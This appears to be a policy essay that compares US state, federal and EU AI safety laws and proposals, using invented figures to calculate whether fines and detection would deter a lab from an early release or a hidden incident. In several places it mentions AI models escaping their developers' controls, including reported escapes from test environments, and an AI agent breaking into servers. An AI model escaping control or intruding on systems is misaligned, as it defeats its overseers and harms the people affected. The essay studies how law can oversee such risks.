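Suppose a lab with $5 billion in yearly revenue is considering two violations. One is an early release, in which the lab skips a test that its safety plan requires, puts a model on sale 120 days sooner and gains $500 million. The other is a hidden incident, in which a model escapes the lab's controls and the lab tells nobody, avoiding $20 million in losses from departing customers and delays. If the cover-up is discovered, this happens after 180 days. These amounts are invented. The lab keeps its gain unless the law takes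 it away, so the break-even detection probability is the gain divided by the loss if caught. Unless otherwise stated, the calculations assume that a court imposes the largest fine the law allows, which makes every law look stronger than it will probably be in practice.

### The California, New York and Illinois laws

California's SB 53 covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. Every covered developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone. The law also prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Only the state attorney general can sue for penalties, which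 are capped at $1 million per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Its maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, but the governor negotiated them down. Illinois has the same deadline and the same maximum for a first violation, and from 2028 it also requires a yearly outside audit. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

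These fines would deter neither violation. The early release brings in 500 times the California maximum and the hidden incident saves 20 times that maximum, so the lab would profit even if it were certain to get caught. A prosecutor could charge several violations, but would have to prove more than 20 to outweigh the savings from one hidden incident. Even if all three states each collected $3 million, the total would be only $9 million. New York's original $30 million penalty would have lowered the break-even chance of getting caught to 67 percent for a repeated hidden incident.

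Lost business could deter a cover-up even though the fines can't. If exposure would cost the lab $60 million in business, its total loss in California would be $61 million, and the break-even chance of detection would be 33 percent. Tripling the fine to $3 million would lower that only to 32 percent. But if employees have a 15 percent chance of exposing the cover-up, adding an independent auditor with the same chance would raise the overall chance of detection to 28 percent. That is still slightly too low to deter the lab, but the Illinois audit brings the state much closer to deterrence than tripling the fine would.

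A developer can also make these laws easier to obey by promising less. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a lab that promises to "consider" outside testing is less likely to commit a violation than one that promises a specific test before every release.

Supporters think that judging SB 53 by its fines misses the point. According to Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report with a dozen co-authors, the law is meant to produce evidence about AI risks while policymakers still know too little to write detailed rules. Companies have most of the expertise, so they design the safety measures and the state checks their claims. The report concedes that California needs better ways to evaluate models and must make sure it hears enough about serious incidents. (One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and one adviser has joined OpenAI.)

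Critics object to letting companies write their own rules. In a letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other groups asked for mandatory government standards with compulsory independent audits. Others think the states already regulate too much. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes a Trump administration strategy of removing rules it considers burdensome so that the United States can stay ahead of China.

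SB 53 can reasonably be defended as a way to gather evidence, and it could be useful even if it deterred nobody. But the state gets most of its evidence from the labs, and labs have the strongest reason to hide the incidents from which the state would learn the most. A law that relies on reports therefore still has to discourage labs from hiding incidents.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose models on the European market, wherever they are based. Developers have extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. They must test these models, reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents without undue delay. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict or withdraw them from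 the market. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a new lab with no sales can be fined.

For the lab with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $150 million. That puts the break-even point for the hidden incident at 13 percent, just below the 15 percent chance that an employee would expose it. If the Commission imposed much less than the maximum, the fine would no longer deter the lab. At $15 million, it would not deter the lab even if detection were certain.

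A $150 million fine is too small to deter the early release. If the Commission also withdrew the model after 30 days, the lab would earn only $125 million and lose $25 million overall. Even then, releasing early would be profitable on average unless the chance of the Commission finding out and acting within those 30 days was above 95 percent.

Another weakness of the Act is that the maximum fine for refusing to hand over documents or give access to a model is the same 3 percent. A lab that expects its documents to lead to the maximum fine may have little financial reason to produce them, unless the Commission fines each offence separately.

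The Commission's planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI will be the first serious test of these powers. Formal proceedings could begin in December 2026, according to Reuters' account of a Bloomberg report. Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the escapes from test environments that the two companies disclosed, because it exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market. If they are right, the size of the fine doesn't matter, because the Act doesn't cover the stage when labs handle their least tested models.

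If the Commission does have jurisdiction, it should fine a lab that came forward less than the lab's expected fine for staying silent. The lab in the example would have a 15 percent chance of a $150 million fine if it stayed silent, so its fine for coming forward should be below $22.5 million.

Companies disagree about whether the European rules are reasonable. In 2025, Meta refused to sign the voluntary code of practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it. Meta must still comply with the Act, so the disagreement is mostly about how developers prove they comply.

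### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties. The bill had been the core of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft they had released seven weeks earlier. The supportive post *Congress moves at tech pace* calls that pace fast for Congress on any subject.

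The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) creates three levels of duty. Every developer of a model above 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending must also publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and undergo a yearly audit. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending must also hire a licensed verification organisation to assess its safety measures continuously. These dollar figures are totals for the previous 36 months, so the revenue thresholds average about $17 million and $1.7 billion a year.

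Detection would be much better than under the state laws. Auditors would get timely access to the records, staff and computer systems they need. The verification organisation would report at least every six months to the government and the lab simultaneously, so the lab would have less chance to soften the reports. The organisation would also have a good incentive to speak up, because it would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had warned the lab and the lab had done nothing.

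The bill's weak point is that each lab still chooses and pays its own auditor. The bill bans payments that depend on the result and any financial interest between auditor and lab, but an auditor who wants next year's contract still has a reason to report favorably. Gujarat had the same problem with its factory audits.

The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, and each day a violation continues counts as another violation. A lab that hides an incident for 180 days misses the 72-hour deadline by 177 days, so it could owe $177 million. At that fine, the break-even chance of exposure is 11 percent. If employees, the auditor and the verification organisation together have a 35 percent chance of exposing the cover-up, a court could impose only a third of the maximum and still deter the lab. For a 30-day cover-up, the maximum fine would be $27 million, which raises the break-even chance to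 74 percent.

Daily fines also discourage late reporting, because the amount a lab would owe if it confessed grows with each day it waits. After 180 days of silence, a lab that confesses owes up to $177 million, while one that stays silent faces a 35 percent chance of paying that fine, or $62 million on average. Congress could fix this by sharply reducing the fine for a lab that reports late but before an investigation begins.

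If a court counted the early release as one violation, the penalty would be at most $120 million, far less than the gain. If it found five violations, it could impose $600 million, which would lower the break-even point to 83 percent. The strength of the law would therefore depend heavily on how courts count violations. The penalty for a large developer that operates without registering is far too low, at $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

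The maximum fine for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day. A lab facing that fine and earning $4.2 million a day from a suspended model would break even at a 42 percent chance of detection, and customers would notice at once if the model was still on sale. Secret use inside the lab is harder to deter. If the model saved the lab $15 million a day in research, the savings would exceed the fine even if detection were certain, so deterrence would depend on the bill's criminal penalty for wilful defiance.

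Because the orders lapse after 45 or 90 days, the government would need a provisional order, a final order and a renewal to cover a safety problem that took six months to fix. The Office of Rep. Trahan says the renewal would require a fresh finding. The time limits protect developers from an indefinite suspension, but the government would have to prove its case repeatedly to keep a dangerous model from being released.

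Some of the bill's definitions could also exclude serious risks. Deaths or damage count as a catastrophe only if they come from a single incident, so ten separate cyberattacks costing $500 million each might not qualify. The government could raise the compute and revenue thresholds by regulation, but not lower them. If training keeps getting more efficient, equally dangerous models will fall below the compute threshold, and the department would have to ask Congress to lower it.

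The most heated dispute was over state law. According to LawAI, Obernolte spent months looking for a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws before Trahan agreed, partly because of the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The July bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, audits or incident reports on catastrophic risk. In its letter, ARI urged Congress not to replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones.

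On penalties alone, the trade would have been good, because the maximum for the hidden incident would have risen from $1 million to $177 million. But an understaffed federal agency could have failed to impose those penalties, and states couldn't have written stronger rules. The bill would let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, which reduces that danger but doesn't remove it. Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version no longer overrides stronger state laws, still sets no binding federal safety standards, and doesn't formally have Obernolte's support.

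### Anthropic's leaked draft

In October 2026, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) adds that independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours of finishing an assessment. Labs could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

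That deadline starts late enough that an evaluator who noticed a danger in the first week of a three-month assessment could apparently wait until the end to report it. Under the FRONTIER Act, the 72 hours begin when the evaluator decides the risk is imminent.

Blocking a model prevents further harm, but by itself it is a poor deterrent. A lab that released a model early and had to withdraw it after 30 days would still have made $125 million. If a block were the only sanction, the lab would have a reason to release early even if the government were certain to step in. A hidden incident that had already ended might not meet the standard for a block.

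Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that the draft is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is now, and could use up Congress's willingness to regulate if it passed. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill* says that, in practice, only the Commerce Department would be able to stop a model. Anthropic called the proposals sensible and said it had been advocating them openly since June. After safety advocates reacted angrily, the company said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

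Some of this criticism applies equally to the bill that critics preferred. The July version of the FRONTIER Act uses nearly the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, and it also makes the Commerce Secretary's emergency order the federal government's only way to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. The larger difference is that the FRONTIER Act imposes daily fines for breaching its duties. Anthropic also has an obvious interest in limiting emergency powers, since the government used one in June to shut down the company's two best models.

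A narrow trigger has a legitimate purpose, which is to give companies the published standard that the June order lacked. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* argues that an emergency law should specify what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order it, and that the shutdown procedure should be tested beforehand. But a clear trigger can still be set low enough to apply to a model before the danger is imminent.

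### The SAFE AI Act and the Senate proposals

US Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and one Republican, released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act on 2 December 2026. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before their release or internal use. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block those that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

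The draft would also let the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how quickly a company's models gain new abilities and require meaningful human oversight of the company's research, so the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These limits would be harder to enforce than a rule about releases, because an evaluator would have to measure progress on unreleased models and judge how much human researchers still contribute.

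The sponsors promise "civil penalties for violations" in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026). Running the calculation backwards shows how large those penalties should be. If an employee has a 15 percent chance of exposing the hidden incident and a government evaluator has a 10 percent chance, the overall chance of detection is 24 percent. The lab would then have to lose at least $85 million, or 1.7 percent of its revenue, to be deterred. A final bill that capped penalties at $1 million would waste much of the benefit of putting evaluators inside the labs.

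An early release would be almost impossible to hide, because the evaluators would know whether they had tested the model. The bill's power to block a release would matter more than any fine. Developers would also be liable when their models took unintended actions against other people or companies. That would give victims a reason to investigate. If an AI agent broke into a company's servers, the company might notice before any inspector did.

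Jacobs says that "no industry gets to police itself", while Maloy emphasises clear rules and room for states to add their own. The bill's main weakness is delay. Emergency powers would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Even if the bill became law in January 2027, those measures would not start until July 2028.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had earlier called for independent monitors inside AI companies. Violations of a licensing law are much easier to detect than violations of SB 53, because a regulator only has to check whether a model on sale has been approved, rather than find out whether a lab skipped a test.

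Easy detection isn't enough to deter a violation if the penalty is smaller than the profit. An older U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy and forbid companies to deploy a covered model unless they cooperated with it. Legisletter's *S. 2938* gives the penalty as at least $1 million a day. A lab earning $4.2 million a day from an unapproved model would still profit after paying that minimum, but a court could impose a higher penalty, and anything above $4.2 million a day would make the release unprofitable.

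MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the bill for taking superintelligence seriously and for requiring a plan for permanent oversight within 360 days. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote in September 2026.

Opponents of licensing say it entrenches large companies, and the arithmetic partly supports them. Suppose approval costs $20 million in testing and staff. That is 0.4 percent of yearly revenue for the $5 billion lab but 40 percent for a company with $50 million in revenue. As long as a training run at the threshold costs $100 million, any company that can afford the run can probably afford the licence. If the cost of the run fell to $34 million within three years, the licence would add nearly 60 percent to it. The objection is therefore weak today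 but will get stronger if the threshold stays fixed. A fee that rises with revenue would partly address it, but a long wait for approval would still hurt a small company more.

Other senators spent September negotiating a "duty of care". Under it, the Commerce Secretary could have asked developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). That would have helped with detection, because labs would have had to produce the evidence and inspectors would not have had to find it. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the negotiators also wanted a power to block unsafe models and would have overridden state AI laws. The talks had stalled by the end of the month, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks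 stall out in Senate*.

A narrower Senate measure would have the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce disclosure by certain AI companies (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). At the other extreme, Senator Sanders's bill would permanently ban artificial superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). That ban would have to work by prevention rather than fines, because a violator who succeeded might be beyond anyone's power to punish.

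All the bills in Congress will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027 unless they pass first. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, so there is still time to change the numbers.

### The White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. The companies face no fine for missing either deadline, so the Accord provides no legal deterrent. In a letter written before the Accord, ARI said that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to."

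Companies may keep these promises anyway, because they depend on the government in other ways. Suppose an auditor costs a lab $10 million a year and the lab has $500 million of federal contracts. The lab would do better to hire the auditor if it saw more than a 2 percent chance that the government would cancel the contracts if it refused. Violations would be easy to detect, since everyone would know by January whether a company had hired an auditor, but the administration might not punish a company it wanted to keep as a partner.

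The government has other leverage. It could issue another order like the one in June. Hashim and colleagues say that the administration in effect already approves new models before release. The FTC can also sue companies for deceiving the public, so it could sue one that announced an audit and never held it, even though the Accord itself is voluntary. Investors could sue if a false safety claim affected the share price.

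These pressures work best on promises that outsiders can check. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a friendly auditor and giving it little access, and outsiders might not know for years. The Accord's supporters can fairly say that it will produce auditors within three months, while Illinois won't require them until 2028. Its value after that will depend on whether the January standards specify what auditors must be allowed to see.

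### Comparing the measures

In the table, "none" means that even certain detection would not make the violation unprofitable through legal penalties alone.

| Measure | Who must obey | What it requires or forbids | How a violation would come to light | What the violator loses | Break-even: early release | Break-even: hidden incident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework, report incidents | Employees, the lab's own reports | Up to $1 million per violation | None | None |
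| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | Similar, with 72-hour reports | Employees, the lab's own reports | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | None | None |
| Illinois law | Large frontier developers | Similar, with yearly audits from 2028 | Employees and auditors | Up to $1 million for a first violation | None | None |
| EU AI Act | Developers selling general-purpose models in Europe | Test models, reduce risks, report incidents | Information requests, model tests, employees | Up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million, and market access | 95 percent with withdrawal after 30 days | 13 percent |
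| FRONTIER Act, July version | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three tiers | Follow a framework, accept audits, report within 72 hours | Auditors, verification organisations, employees | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None for one violation, 83 percent for five | 11 percent |
| Anthropic's draft | Frontier labs | Accept evaluations | Evaluators whom labs may pay | Use of the model, if the risk is imminent | None if a block is the only sanction | None if a block is the only sanction |
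| SAFE AI Act draft | Frontier labs | Meet government standards | Government evaluators inside labs | Civil penalties and the right to release | Mostly prevention | 24 percent if the penalty is $85 million |
| MONITOR Act | Developers of advanced models | No release without approval | The release is public | The right to release | Mostly prevention | Depends on the penalty |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Developers of advanced models | No deployment without evaluation | The release is public | At least $1 million a day | None at the minimum fine | Not its main target |
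| White House Accord | Companies that signed | Hire auditors, form safety teams | Public announcements | Nothing by law, perhaps contracts and goodwill | None | None |

The EU Act and the FRONTIER Act look much stronger against a hidden incident than the state laws do, but hardly any measure has fines that can deter a lab from an early release worth $500 million. Bills that require government approval or evaluation before release would handle that case best. A higher fine would help, but it would have to be larger than any these legislatures have proposed.

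### Redesigning California's law

California's SB 53 is the weakest of the enacted laws because it has the lowest maximum penalty and doesn't require an outside audit. Suppose the state wants the law to deter developers from hiding incidents, and that currently only employees can expose a hidden incident, with a 15 percent chance of doing so.

To improve detection, California could assign each large developer an auditor, paid from a common fund, and place a state evaluator in its offices. If the auditor has a 15 percent chance of detecting a cover-up and the evaluator has a 10 percent chance, as before, the overall chance of detection rises to 35 percent. California could also increase the penalty. Instead of paying $1 million, the lab would give up the $20 million it saved and pay a fine of $50 million, or 1 percent of its revenue. The lab has no financial reason to attempt a cover-up once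 its average loss exceeds $20 million.

| Version of the law | Chance of detection | Loss if caught | Average legal loss | Average loss if exposure also costs $60 million in business |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As enacted | 15 percent | $1 million | $150,000 | $9.2 million |
| Better detection only | 35 percent | $1 million | $350,000 | $21.4 million |
| Higher penalty only | 15 percent | $70 million | $10.5 million | $19.5 million |
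| Both changes | 35 percent | $70 million | $24.5 million | $45.5 million |

If customers don't care about the cover-up, the state needs both better detection and the much larger fine. If exposure would cost the lab $60 million in business, better detection is barely enough by itself, while the larger fine alone falls slightly short. Better detection has more effect in that case because it raises the chance of losing the customers as well as the chance of paying the fine.

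Improving detection first also makes the fine easier to pass into law, because the fine can be smaller. On top of forfeiture, the state would need a fine of about $113 million at a 15 percent chance of detection, but only about $37 million at 35 percent. The state could charge the cost of auditors and evaluators to the few companies large enough to need them.

Even the redesigned law would not stop the early release. With the gain forfeited and a $50 million fine, the break-even point is 91 percent, far above 35 percent. To deter the release by fines alone, California would need to fine the lab about $929 million on top of forfeiture, or almost 19 percent of its yearly revenue. It would be easier to require the evaluator to confirm, before the model goes on sale, that the lab has run the tests it promised. The lab could still release the model without that confirmation, but the state would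 know the same day and could ask a court to stop the sales before most of the $500 million came in.
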